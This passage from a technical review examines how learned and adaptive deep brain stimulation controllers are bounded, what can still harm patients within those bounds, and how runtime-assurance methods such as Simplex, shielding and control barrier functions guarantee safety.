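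Afshar and colleagues' policy dealt with this by treating after-discharges as a separate state. When it detected one, it stopped stimulating, lowered the amplitude by 0.1 V and set a new ceiling. When beta activity was no longer suppressed, it raised the amplitude by 0.05 V at a time to check whether the ceiling still applied. In one run it started at 1.7 V, caused an after-discharge and dropped to 1.6 V, which worked for one cycle. It then climbed through 1.65 V back to 1.7 V and caused another after-discharge.

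The shut-off reduced the harm. In an earlier test at 1.5 V, about half of the stimulation periods led to after-discharges that continued after stimulation ended. With automatic detection, none did, although there were only 12 trials. But the policy found the upper end of the safe range by exceeding it, and its ceiling was part of the controller. A fixed limit just below 1.5 V, set from the same data, would have prevented the after-discharges altogether, though suppression might have been weaker.

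### Reinforcement learning on simulated brains

In recent work, algorithms make more of the decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its behaviour to increase that score. A designer can restrict the stimulation amplitude by leaving strong stimulation out of the action set (the list or range of actions available to the agent), penalising it in the reward, or adding a separate limiter that checks each action before it takes effect.

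Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, used the first two. Despite the title, they trained and tested their agent on a computer model of the brain regions involved in Parkinson's disease. "In-vivo" refers to the readings they chose, which a device could obtain from a living patient, so that training could continue after implantation.

Every tenth of a second, the agent picks a rate of up to 185 Hz and an amplitude of up to 5,000 µA/cm². The amplitude measures current entering the model's neurons, so it doesn't convert directly to milliamperes at an electrode. The agent's networks produce numbers between −1 and 1, which the program rescales to the permitted ranges, so the agent can't select more than the maximum if the rescaling code is correct. On a real implant, that code would be part of the controller, so a separate clamp would still be useful.

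The reward is much weaker protection, because it only penalises strong stimulation, and the agent will still choose it if the expected benefit is large enough. The reward gives a weight of 0.68 to a measure of disease activity and 0.32 to a measure of power use. Rate makes up 85 per cent of the power measure and amplitude 15 per cent, so amplitude has a weight of only 0.048 in the total. If both measures run from 0 to 1, the agent gains by going from half to full amplitude whenever this improves the disease measure by more than about 0.035.

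After training, the agent's current averaged 1,690 µA/cm², compared with 2,500 for constant stimulation, and it used 31 per cent less power. It also reduced the model's beta activity 7 per cent further.

Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and tracks how well each one works. Their list had 31 options: no stimulation, and 30 combinations of six rates and five amplitudes. The algorithm tries every option once, for one second, and discards the worst. It then mostly uses the best remaining option, but occasionally tries one at random, less often as time goes on.

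The algorithm settled in under two minutes, almost always on 155 Hz and 1,000 µA/cm². The team ran it on two small processors but simulated the brain. A clinician could read the list of every setting the algorithm might use, and a patient could reject one. To test this, the team removed the preferred setting after 75 rounds, as if the patient had reported discomfort, and the algorithm settled on the second best by round 111.

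The opening trials would be the difficult part for a person. The algorithm has to try all 31 entries, and 18 of them have a higher amplitude than the 2,500 µA/cm² that the team treats as a typical constant setting. It repeats these trials whenever a timer runs out or beta activity changes, so every entry would have to be tolerable, not only the one it eventually settles on. The reported power savings exclude this exploration stage.

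Gupta and colleagues say earlier work found their range of settings safe in living tissue. But one of the works they cite for this is the simulation by Carter and colleagues, which can't show that.

An agent can also be designed without control over amplitude. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* by Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), also a simulation study, the agent chooses only whether to deliver a pulse at each step. The designer fixes the pulse, so the agent can't make it stronger, though it can deliver pulses more often.

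The reward does little to discourage that. If average beta power is B, the reward is (10 × (B − 0.35))² when B is below 0.35, and the negative of that otherwise. For example, the reward is 1 when B is 0.25 and −4 when B is 0.55. The formula has no term for the number of pulses, so any limit on the total has to come from outside the reward.

A model predictive controller uses a model to predict how the brain will respond over the next several steps, calculates the best sequence of outputs, applies the first and then repeats the calculation. In *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Steffen and Cannon (2025) used neural networks as the model. In tests with a simulated beta response and data from patients, their controller reduced both tracking error and control activity by more than 20 per cent compared with existing algorithms. Designers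 can include a maximum amplitude in the calculation to keep each planned output within it, but the controller then enforces its own limit.

### Learned control in people

Gao, Feng and colleagues tested a learned controller in four people with Parkinson's disease during monthly clinic visits (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, 2023). The patients had a Medtronic research implant that let software outside the device adjust the stimulation amplitude. This test was already an exception when Steffen and Cannon wrote that only simple control algorithms had run in living patients.

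Most of the learning happened between patient visits. At each visit, the system recorded brain activity, stimulation and the results. The team then trained new controllers on all the data collected so far. A second model, fitted to the same kind of data, estimated how well each new controller would perform, and the team took the most promising ones to the next visit. The team also compressed the networks so they could run fast enough.

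This arrangement spares patients most of the trial and error, but the data still needs some variety, which a controller that picks amplitudes at random within a set range can provide early on. If the second model's estimate is bad, a poor controller could reach the clinic, where the patient would depend on the amplitude range and the staff in the room for protection.

The learned controller treated symptoms about as well as constant stimulation while using significantly less energy. The team compared the two using tests of slowness, tremor readings from a watch, patients' ratings and brain recordings. The study tested four people at supervised visits, which is too few to reveal rare failures, and it didn't cover months of use at home.

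A much simpler controller has also matched the clinical results of constant stimulation with less power. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes the trial, which recruited six people and was led by Dennis Turner, who also worked on Gao and colleagues' study. It used a proportional-integral controller, which bases its output on the present error and the accumulated past error. Without a direct comparison between the two controllers, it is hard to attribute the power savings to learning.

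The table compares the learned systems by what they controlled.

| System | Tested in | What the controller chose | Bound on amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afshar and colleagues | One sheep | Amplitude or a prepared program | Preset boundaries, with a fallback triggered from outside the implant during development |
| Gao and colleagues | Four people | Amplitude | A set range for random exploration |
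| Carter and colleagues | Simulated brain | Rate and amplitude | Action range, with a penalty in the reward |
| Gupta and colleagues | Simulated brain | One of 31 settings | Action list, with a penalty in the reward |
| Ravivarapu and colleagues | Simulated brain | Pulse or no pulse | Fixed pulse |

Learning can also help a clinician find settings, which the device then keeps constant. Bayesian optimisation suits this task because it needs few trials. It estimates the effects of untested settings from the results of tested ones, and uses those estimates and their uncertainty to choose the next setting to try. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani and colleagues, 2022) used this method in patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. The safety constraints matter because the most informative setting to try next may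 cause side effects.

Visual prostheses, which stimulate the visual system to produce spots of light, are harder to control because an encoder has to turn each camera image into currents for many electrodes at once. In *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*, van der Grinten and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to do this using a simulation of what the patient would see, and restricted it to a fixed set of current levels. This again bounds the action set, but only for each electrode separately. If 100 electrodes are all at their permitted maximum, the tissue receives 100 times the current of one, so the limiter also needs to cap the total.

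## What can still go wrong when every limit is respected?

A stimulator can deliver only permitted pulses and still harm the patient. The controller may select a poor setting within the limits or respond to a false reading. Stimulation may cause side effects at doses too low to damage tissue, or it may stop when the patient depends on it. Energy from another machine can also reach the brain through the lead without passing through the generator's circuits.

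### Oscillation inside the range

*Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* describes an attempt to make adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease fast enough to respond to single bursts of beta activity, which last about half a second to a second. In supervised sessions with three people with a Medtronic research implant, the researchers let the controller ramp between zero and the patient's usual constant amplitude in 200 to 300 milliseconds.

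In every patient tested this way, stimulation began to rise and fall at a rate set by its own ramps, regardless of what the patient's brain was doing. One patient's range was 0 to 3 mA with 90 µs pulses, so a clamp at 3 mA would have passed every pulse. At 3 mA, such a pulse has a charge density of 4.5 µC/cm² on a standard contact, which is 15 per cent of the usual limit.

The cause was an electrical disturbance in the recording. The implant measures the difference between two contacts on either side of the stimulating one, so a disturbance that reaches both equally should cancel out. But the contacts' electrical properties always differ slightly, so the two inputs settle at different speeds after a sudden change in stimulation. If 1,000 µV remained on one input and 950 µV on the other, the subtraction would leave 50 µV. The disturbances in patients were larger than 50 µV and more than ten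 times the size of the brain rhythm.

This kind of disturbance contains many frequencies, including those in the beta band, so the controller detected a burst and raised the stimulation. The ramp caused another disturbance, which the controller counted as another burst. The researchers call this a re-entrant loop.

They reproduced the disturbance in a circuit simulation of two different implants, then in one of those implants on a bench and in salt water. On the bench, switching 3 mA on or off disturbed the recording for 700 to 1,000 milliseconds. This happened even when the two sensing electrodes had the same area, so carefully matching their areas would not have removed the disturbance completely.

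The capacitors that block direct current for safety contribute to the problem. Because devices need them, designers put a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes, at the input of the sensing circuit, and this filter largely determines how long the disturbance lasts. Earlier experiments with fast adaptive stimulation used amplifiers outside the body without these filters and capacitors, so they showed little sign of the loop.

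The simplest fix was to make the controller ignore its sensor for a while after each change. Ignoring it for 700 milliseconds or more broke the loop, but the patient then received too little stimulation when the next real burst arrived. In a 72-year-old man, the team combined several smaller changes:

- They raised the filter's cut-off from 0.85 to 8.6 Hz. In a simple filter, this shortens the time constant, which governs how quickly a disturbance fades, from about 187 to 19 milliseconds.
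- They calculated beta power from a shorter stretch of recording, 256 milliseconds long, so that a disturbance dropped out of the calculation sooner.
- They made the controller ignore its sensor for 550 milliseconds after each threshold crossing.
- They narrowed the amplitude range to between 2 and 2.6 mA, since smaller changes cause smaller disturbances.

Stimulation then varied irregularly, as it should if it is tracking brain activity. The published trace covers only ten seconds in one patient, so it shows the fix can work but not that it would keep working at home.

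The narrower range also capped each swing at 0.6 mA, compared with 3 mA in the earlier example. An amplitude limit can therefore make an oscillation milder but can't stop it. Stopping it would take a state-dependent limit, such as a cap on how many times per minute stimulation may change direction. Slower controllers track changes that take minutes or hours, so they can avoid the loop more easily by ignoring the sensor for the whole ramp.

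### False readings

A controller can follow its rule and still give the wrong dose if its reading is false. The heart is a common source of false readings because its electrical signal is about a thousand times as large as the brain signals the implant records, and many generators sit near it in the chest.

Sousa and Tinkhauser (2025), in *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?*, report the case of a 41-year-old man with a Percept stimulator whose generator was on the left side of his chest, at his request. During setup of the adaptive mode, his heartbeat appeared in the supposed brain signal as regular peaks at 89 a minute. In single-threshold mode, these peaks repeatedly triggered stimulation. They shrank when he raised his arms, which moves the generator further from the heart. In dual-threshold mode, the device averages the signal over 1.2 seconds instead of 0.1, so the peaks blurred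 into a raised level that looked like ordinary beta power. Raising his arms then slowly lowered the stimulation.

The doctors do not report that this injured him, and they say stimulation that follows the heart might even benefit some patients. Heart activity and beta power tend to fall at night and rise during the day, so a long-term recording may look convincing even when the signal comes from the heart. The doctors recommend checking for peaks at the patient's heart rate and then asking the patient to raise both arms.

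A single check for heartbeat contamination at the start may miss contamination that appears later. *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals* (2025) describes a trial with electrodes in the thalamus. Everyone with an older type of lead had contamination at the first research visit. Half of those with the newer type, four people, also had it, but in three of them it first appeared around the fifteenth month. The leads in that trial passed through a fluid-filled space in the brain, so the rate of contamination may differ in Parkinson's disease.

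Surgeons can reduce the risk of contamination by placing the generator on the right, although Sousa and Tinkhauser note that contamination can still occur there. Active recharge also reduces this risk.

The pulses of a second implant can contaminate the reading in a similar way, which is why there is a rule against using Percept's adaptive mode in anyone with more than one implant. The interference can be strong enough that one implant's pulses can be used deliberately to drive another on the opposite side of the brain, according to *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces*. If two adaptive devices drove each other by accident, each might keep responding to changes in the other.

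In spinal cord stimulation, theft detectors and induction cookers can add electrical noise to the recording, and even a clean recording can be misleading. When the stimulating and recording electrodes move away from the cord, each pulse activates fewer nerve fibres, and less of the response from those fibres is picked up. Marks and colleagues explain that a controller that brings the reading back to its target therefore activates more fibres than it did before the movement. They consider this error smaller than the variation patients experience with a fixed current, so the closed loop can still be an improvement.

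Current adaptive brain stimulators have only basic built-in protection. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, lists amplitude limits, signal smoothing and refractory periods, during which the controller can't respond again. It judges these insufficient against interference from movement or outside sources. An amplitude limit caps the dose that a false reading can cause, but it doesn't help the controller detect that the reading is false.

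### Side effects at ordinary doses

Stimulation can cause unwanted effects at doses far below those that damage tissue, by activating healthy neurons near the target or by activating the target too strongly. The FDA lists the same possible effects for constant and adaptive deep brain stimulation, including slurred speech, trouble swallowing, loss of balance, involuntary movements, depression, aggression, euphoria and suicidal thoughts.

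Busch and colleagues saw several problems while adjusting the adaptive mode, including worse speech, stronger involuntary movements and more rapid swings in symptoms. Four of the eight patients had spells of involuntary movement even though stimulation was adapting properly. These problems all occurred well below the usual charge density limit, as did the seizure-like activity in Afshar and colleagues' sheep.

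Some side effects appear only in situations that a clinic visit doesn't reproduce. The FDA's *Risk of loss of coordination during water-related activities in Parkinson’s Patients* (2020) reports 16 people with deep brain stimulators who had difficulty swimming or nearly drowned. It also lists ten deaths: six during swimming, two in a bath and two in unspecified water activities. Several of those affected had been skilled swimmers before surgery.

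In some cases, coordination in the water improved after a clinician reprogrammed the device or the patient temporarily turned it off, which suggests that the stimulation had impaired it. The FDA could not estimate how often this happens and found no link to a particular lead, lead position or pattern of stimulation. Parkinson's disease also affects coordination, so stimulation may not have caused every death.

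The clinician's amplitude range has to prevent these effects, because a charge limit set to avoid tissue damage allows about ten times an ordinary dose on a standard contact. But the clinician can base the range only on effects that someone has noticed. A patient who speaks and walks well at 2.5 mA in the clinic may still be unable to swim at that setting.

### When stimulation stops

An output of zero satisfies any upper limit, but it can be dangerous for someone who has relied on stimulation for years. Losing stimulation can cause a withdrawal syndrome that *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a guideline from the German Society of Neurology, describes as potentially life-threatening. Within hours or days of the device failing, the patient becomes severely rigid and almost unable to move, develops a fever and may lose control of functions such as blood pressure. Changing the medication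 is not enough, and recovery depends on restoring stimulation. The guideline describes its evidence as weak, drawn from a few case reports and small series.

In *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 210 patients and found 28 whose stimulator batteries had run down or shut off. Most of the 28 remained stable or had a temporary worsening of their movement symptoms, but three (11 per cent) needed intensive care. With so few cases, the true risk could plausibly be from about 2 to 28 per cent. The patients' medication doses before surgery did not predict who would become severely ill.

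One of the three patients had been receiving 60 µs pulses of 2.7 mA on one side of the brain and 2.8 mA on the other. On a standard contact, that gives a charge density below 3 µC/cm², which is a tenth of the usual limit. No charge limit would have restricted these pulses, and the patient became critically ill after they stopped.

Azar, Jaber and colleagues (2022), in *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome*, describe another emergency of this kind after a stimulator's battery ran down. The other two patients in their report had stopped taking their Parkinson's medication, so suddenly losing either stimulation or medication can cause the syndrome.

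A device with a flat battery or a broken lead can't maintain the clinician's lower limit or fall back to constant stimulation. *Diagnosis and treatment of Parkinson´s disease*, another guideline from the German society, recommends checking the battery every three to six months and restoring stimulation early if it fails.

A limiter that cuts the output at the first sign of trouble protects the patient from overstimulation but creates a risk of withdrawal.

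### Heat from outside

Diathermy treats tissue with energy from radio waves, microwaves or ultrasound, often to warm it. In a patient with an implanted lead, radio-frequency or microwave energy can travel along the wire and heat the tissue around the electrodes. The generator does not produce this energy, so limits on its output do not prevent the heating.

*DBS and diathermy interaction induces severe CNS damage* (Nutt, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) is the original injury report. A man with Parkinson's disease received radio-frequency diathermy to his upper jaw, which left him in a vegetative state with permanent damage deep in his brain and in the brainstem.

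Plum, in *Diathermy Plus Deep Brain Stimulation can Destroy Brain Regions*, adds that the patient was 70 and had recently had teeth removed. The next day, he had half an hour of diathermy on each cheek to speed the healing of his gums. He became drowsy after the first cheek and comatose after the second. Fifty days later, he seemed to have only minimal awareness.

The FDA's *Diathermy Interactions with Implanted Leads and Implanted Systems with Leads* (2002) reports that two patients with deep brain stimulators died after receiving diathermy, one following oral surgery and the other as part of treatment for a curved spine. An undated Medtronic advisory also describes two cases but reports that both patients were still in comas, so it may be older. The advisory adds that the injury can happen when the stimulator and the diathermy machine are both working properly.

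Turning off the stimulator doesn't remove the danger from diathermy. In laboratory tests, the FDA found that heating could occur even when the lead was no longer connected to an implant. Surgeons often leave leads in place after removing the rest of the system, so a patient who no longer has a stimulator may still be at risk. The FDA did not expect ultrasound diathermy to interact with leads in this way, but Medtronic's current labelling rules out all three types of diathermy.

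Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also uses radio waves. The FDA (2005) described several serious injuries, including coma and permanent neurological impairment, in patients with neurostimulators who had MRI scans. It considered heating at the electrodes the likely cause. *Permanent neurological deficit related to magnetic resonance imaging* (Henderson, Tkach and colleagues, 2005) reports a case in which a scan of the lower back heated an electrode in the brain and caused permanent injury.

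Patients with deep brain stimulators can have MRI scans safely if staff follow the manufacturer's instructions. Henderson and colleagues warn against assuming that conditions safe for one scanner or implant position are safe for another. Safety with both MRI and diathermy depends on someone asking about implants first, and that person may be a dentist or physiotherapist who has never programmed a stimulator.

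### Titration, monitoring and fallback

A suitable charge limit protects against one kind of injury, tissue damage from the generator's own pulses. Clinicians have to manage most of the remaining risk from stimulation, starting with titration, which means gradually adjusting the dose to the patient. Marks and colleagues advise finding the dose above which each patient's symptoms improve and the dose above which side effects appear.

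In Parkinson's disease, the appropriate upper and lower limits can change with medication. Busch and colleagues recommend choosing the upper limit when medication has worn off, to make sure it is strong enough, then testing the same amplitude when medication is working, to see what would happen if a false reading drove stimulation to the upper limit then. They also found that choosing the lower limit while medication was working had made it too low in four of the eight patients. In such cases, they suggest finding the minimum effective dose of stimulation when medication has worn off.

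Limits chosen this way leave the controller less room to adapt, so Busch and colleagues suggest gradually restoring the original range once the clinician no longer sees a mismatch between symptoms and stimulation.

Monitoring can catch problems that develop later if the record is detailed enough. Percept's long-term log stores ten-minute averages, which can show that stimulation has been stuck at a limit all morning. But if the amplitude oscillated with each cycle lasting less than a second, the averages would look steady.

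Falling back to constant stimulation would end an oscillation or a response to a false reading, but something has to trigger the fallback. A heartbeat that resembles beta power may not trigger it, because the device may appear to be adapting normally. *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* recommends that future implants detect re-entrant loops and switch to constant stimulation automatically.

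These adjustments take a lot of clinical time. Busch and colleagues' patients needed an average of 7.8 programming visits, and one needed 13. Another patient, who had only minor symptoms on constant stimulation, returned to it before the adjustments were complete because the expected benefit did not seem worth the extra visits.

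## Under what conditions does an outside limit guarantee safety?

A patient can be harmed even when every limiter works, so a guarantee has to specify which harm it rules out. The simplest guarantee against a specific harm has two premises: every output passes through the limiter, and no output the limiter allows can cause that harm in any state the system can be in. If both are true, no controller can cause that harm, however it was designed or trained.

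A controller can cause the harm only through one of its outputs in some particular state. Any output that takes effect has passed the limiter, and the outputs the limiter allows are harmless in every state. Therefore no controller can cause the harm.

The argument doesn't depend on how the controller chose its output, so a learned controller needs no proof of its own, and neither does its next version. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the safety mechanism doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex.

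*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives an example from ordinary programming. A fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one, bubble sort, has been proved correct. A small wrapper lets the fast program reorder the list without adding, deleting or changing items, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct with any untrusted sorter, even a person. This works because checking is much easier than sorting. Checking a list of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can need almost half a million to sort it.

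The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the "state" has to include the effects of earlier outputs. In a rat study by Hardian and colleagues, for example, the same pulse caused visible harm only after many repetitions.

### Ten safe steps and an unsafe one

Suppose a position starts at 0, with a wall at 10, and the limiter cuts every step to at most 1. After ten full steps the position is 10, and the limiter still allows an eleventh, which crosses the wall. Lowering the limit to 0.1 only delays the crossing to step 101.

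A state-dependent limit prevents the position from passing the wall at 10. If p is the present position, the limiter allows a step of at most 1 or 10 − p, whichever is smaller, so the next position is at most p + (10 − p) = 10. Because the position starts at or below 10, it never exceeds 10, whatever the controller requests.

However, the limiter now needs an accurate measurement of p. If the sensor reads 0.5 too low, the limiter keeps allowing steps until the true position is 10.5. The limiter also relies on a model of what a request does, in this case that requesting a step of 1 moves the position by 1. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

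A designer can allow for errors of known size. Suppose the wall is at 10, the sensor is wrong by up to 0.5, and each step may overshoot by up to 0.1. If the limiter subtracts 0.6 from the permitted step and blocks movement when nothing is left, the position never crosses the wall. But if the sensor reads 0.5 too high, movement may stop at 8.9, and a controller that needs to reach 9.5 can't complete its task.

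Momentum makes the problem harder. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is still in the "constraint set", the states that break no rule at present. But stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of about 167 g, so the car is outside the "safe set", from which the system can go on obeying the rule for ever. A limiter has to keep the system in the safe set. For a car at position p with speed v and maximum braking b, that means:

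p + v²/(2b) ≤ 10

With b = 1, a car at speed 2 has to start braking by position 8, and a car at speed 4 by position 2.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

Lui Sha set out the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple baseline controller that someone has verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control interval:

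1. The advanced controller proposes an output.
2. The decision module works out where that output could take the system by the end of the interval.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from there, the output goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as "recoverable" if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. It also describes a common shortcut, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the system can move in one interval, and the decision module switches to the baseline controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

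In the car example, the baseline controller brakes. Suppose the car's speed is 2, each interval lasts 0.5, and the advanced controller requests a constant speed. The car would travel 1 unit during the interval and need 2 more to stop. If it starts the interval at position 6.9, it would stop at 9.9, so the request goes ahead. If it starts at 7.2, it would stop at 10.2, so the baseline controller brakes instead.

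The decision module only needs to check whether the system can recover from a command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha applies the same reasoning to people. After surgery, a patient may press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. In the Boeing 777, a complex controller normally flies the plane, but it should stay within the range that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, could handle.

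*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If an operating system fault stops the decision module or the baseline controller, safety is no longer guaranteed. This weakness resembles the common-cause failures of implants. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the decision module and the baseline controller on a separate chip.

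Verifying a baseline controller in advance can also be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that step with runtime checks and prove that the system is still safe. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

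*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes one such check. Before each action, the system simulates taking the action and then switching to the fallback. If the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still, the system takes the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which the previous check has already shown to lead to a safe state.

### Shielding: blocking actions that lead to a dead end

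A shield removes dangerous actions from a learned controller's choices. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one by treating safety as a game. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step", and supplies a coarse model of how the surroundings can respond. A program combines the rule and the model into a game in which the surroundings move, then the controller moves, and the controller loses if it ever breaks the rule.

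The program then finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing, however the surroundings behave. The shield allows an action only if it leads to another of these states. Pinisetty and colleagues' pacemaker enforcers depend on a similar search for dead ends.

Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in under a second.

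The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 93 could add 6 litres during the three-second delay before the valve may close again, bringing the tank to 99. Opening it at 94 could bring the tank to 100 and break the rule. The 93-litre limit depends on that delay, so a clamp on the flow rate would not have provided it.

The shield also interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only when that action could lead to a violation under the model. But its guarantee doesn't cover behaviour the model excludes. For example, if water flowed in at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank. In the game, any departure from the model counts as a win for the controller, so the program doesn't account for one.

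### Control barrier functions: making the smallest correction

Simplex and a shield can override a request abruptly, whereas control barrier functions can slow a system down as it nears the edge of the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

A barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the wall, h = 10 − p. The limiter allows an output only if h changes at a rate that satisfies:

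dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The inequality lets h fall quickly when h is large but not at all when h reaches zero, so the system can't cross the boundary.

Suppose the controller sets the speed u directly and α(h) = 0.5h. Moving forwards reduces h at rate u, so the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − p). The limit is 3 at position 4 and 0.5 at position 9. If the controller requests r, the limiter chooses the permitted u closest to it:

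minimise (u − r)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The limiter leaves a requested speed of 2 unchanged at position 4 and cuts it to 0.5 at position 9. With a single output, the limiter is the stimulator's clamp with an upper bound that shrinks near the wall. With several outputs, such as steering and braking, a computer finds the permitted combination nearest to the request by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

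Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) add in *Control Barrier Functions* that if noise pushes the system out of the safe set, the same inequality requires it to move back toward the set. At position 10.4, for example, h is −0.4 and the highest permitted speed is −0.2, so the system has to reverse.

The simple barrier 10 − p isn't enough for a car, because the pedals change its speed first and its position only later. Ames and colleagues describe extended versions for such cases. The optimisation can also have no solution if safety requires more than the motors or brakes can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify, for certain systems, a region where this can't happen.

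### What each method needs, and what it costs

| Method | What the designer must supply | Where the main cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A trusted controller and the states from which it can recover, or a model for simulating it | Verifying the trusted controller in advance, or simulating it in every interval |
| Shielding | A formal safety rule and a model of every response the surroundings may make | Solving the game in advance |
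| Control barrier function | Equations for how the system moves and a valid barrier function | Finding the function, since each correction is usually quick |

All three also need to know the current state, which a fixed clamp does not.

The computation needed to find the largest possible safe set grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. If a computer divides each variable into 100 values, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. According to Hsu and colleagues, the exact calculation is limited to about six continuous variables. A designer can reduce the computation by leaving out variables that don't affect the rule, such as the heater's energy use in the water tank's shield. Barrier functions don't require a grid of states, but Hsu and colleagues note that there is no general method for finding one, and existing methods don't work well for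 complex robots.

Neural networks can estimate the safe set for larger systems, but the limiter then contains a learned component. Hsu and colleagues say these estimates alone do not guarantee safety. Simulating the fallback before each action can restore the guarantee, provided the simulation is accurate.

### Six conditions

The proof and the methods lead to six conditions for a limiter that is both safe and worth having:

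1. All routes to the harm pass through the limiter. The proof says nothing about an output that goes around it.
2. Someone can state the harm as a threshold on something the system measures. The limiter can't enforce a rule that nobody has written, or one that depends on a quantity it can't observe.
3. The check is fast enough to finish before the output can do harm. Sha lists timeliness among the properties that engineers have to verify.
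4. A safe fallback exists in every state the limiter permits. Hsu and colleagues show that every limiter of this kind relies on a fallback, even if it never has to use it.
5. The controller can't alter the limiter. This has to cover the stored bounds and any readings the limiter relies on, since a false reading of p moves the wall as effectively as a new bound.
6. The envelope leaves room for useful work. Safety alone doesn't require this, because a robot that never moves will never hit anything.

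The second condition is especially hard to meet outside a controlled setting. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines an open environment as one in which designers can't list every relevant situation in advance. In road traffic, for example, a danger may arise that none of a limiter's rules covers, even if the limiter enforces them perfectly.

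The table scores neurostimulators on two kinds of harm. The first is tissue damage from the device's own pulses, and the second is side effects or loss of treatment.

| Condition | Tissue damage from pulses | Side effects or loss of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All routes pass the limiter | Met for pulses, which all leave through the output stage | Partly met, because a flat battery or broken lead can end treatment without a request |
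| Measurable threshold | Partly met, because charge is easy to calculate but predicts damage poorly | Partly met, because the clinician can miss effects that appear only outside the clinic |
| Fast enough | Met | Met for limits on amplitude |
| Safe fallback in every state | Met, because zero output can't damage tissue | Partly met, because constant stimulation needs a working generator |
| Controller can't alter the limiter | Mostly met, although some limits share an implant with the controller | Mostly met, for the same reason |
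| Room for useful work | Met, because ordinary doses are about a tenth of the usual charge limit | Partly met, because narrow bounds leave little room to adapt |

Speed is the easiest condition for a stimulator to meet. Saluda's charge monitor updates its total roughly eight times during a 60 µs pulse. An amplitude clamp acts before the pulse begins.

Tissue damage is unusually easy to limit because a few numbers describe each pulse and switching off is always an acceptable response to that particular danger. But for a patient at risk of withdrawal, stopping stimulation is also dangerous.

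A limiter that only partly meets the conditions can still reduce risk. Hess and colleagues express risk as the product of four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, the chance that it leads to a critical event, the chance that nothing controls that event, and the chance that severe harm follows. If a limiter lowers the third factor from one in two to one in 50 and the others stay the same, the risk falls 25-fold. That reduction is worthwhile, but it depends on estimates of how often the limiter works, which a guarantee would make unnecessary.

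### How a limiter affects learning

Although the guarantee covers every controller, a learned controller may depend more on the limiter's accuracy than a hand-written one. Suppose the reward in the wall example increases with position. The best permitted strategy is to go to 10 and stay there, so the controller will spend most of its time where an error in the limit matters most. If the sensor reads 0.5 too low, this controller would cross the wall on its first run, while a controller that stays around 5 might have no trouble.

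A controller that repeatedly issues commands that would cross the boundary can also make the system jerk back and forth, as the limiter keeps overriding it and then returning control. A barrier function can smooth this motion by intervening earlier. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a single setting that adjusts how aggressively the limiter intervenes.

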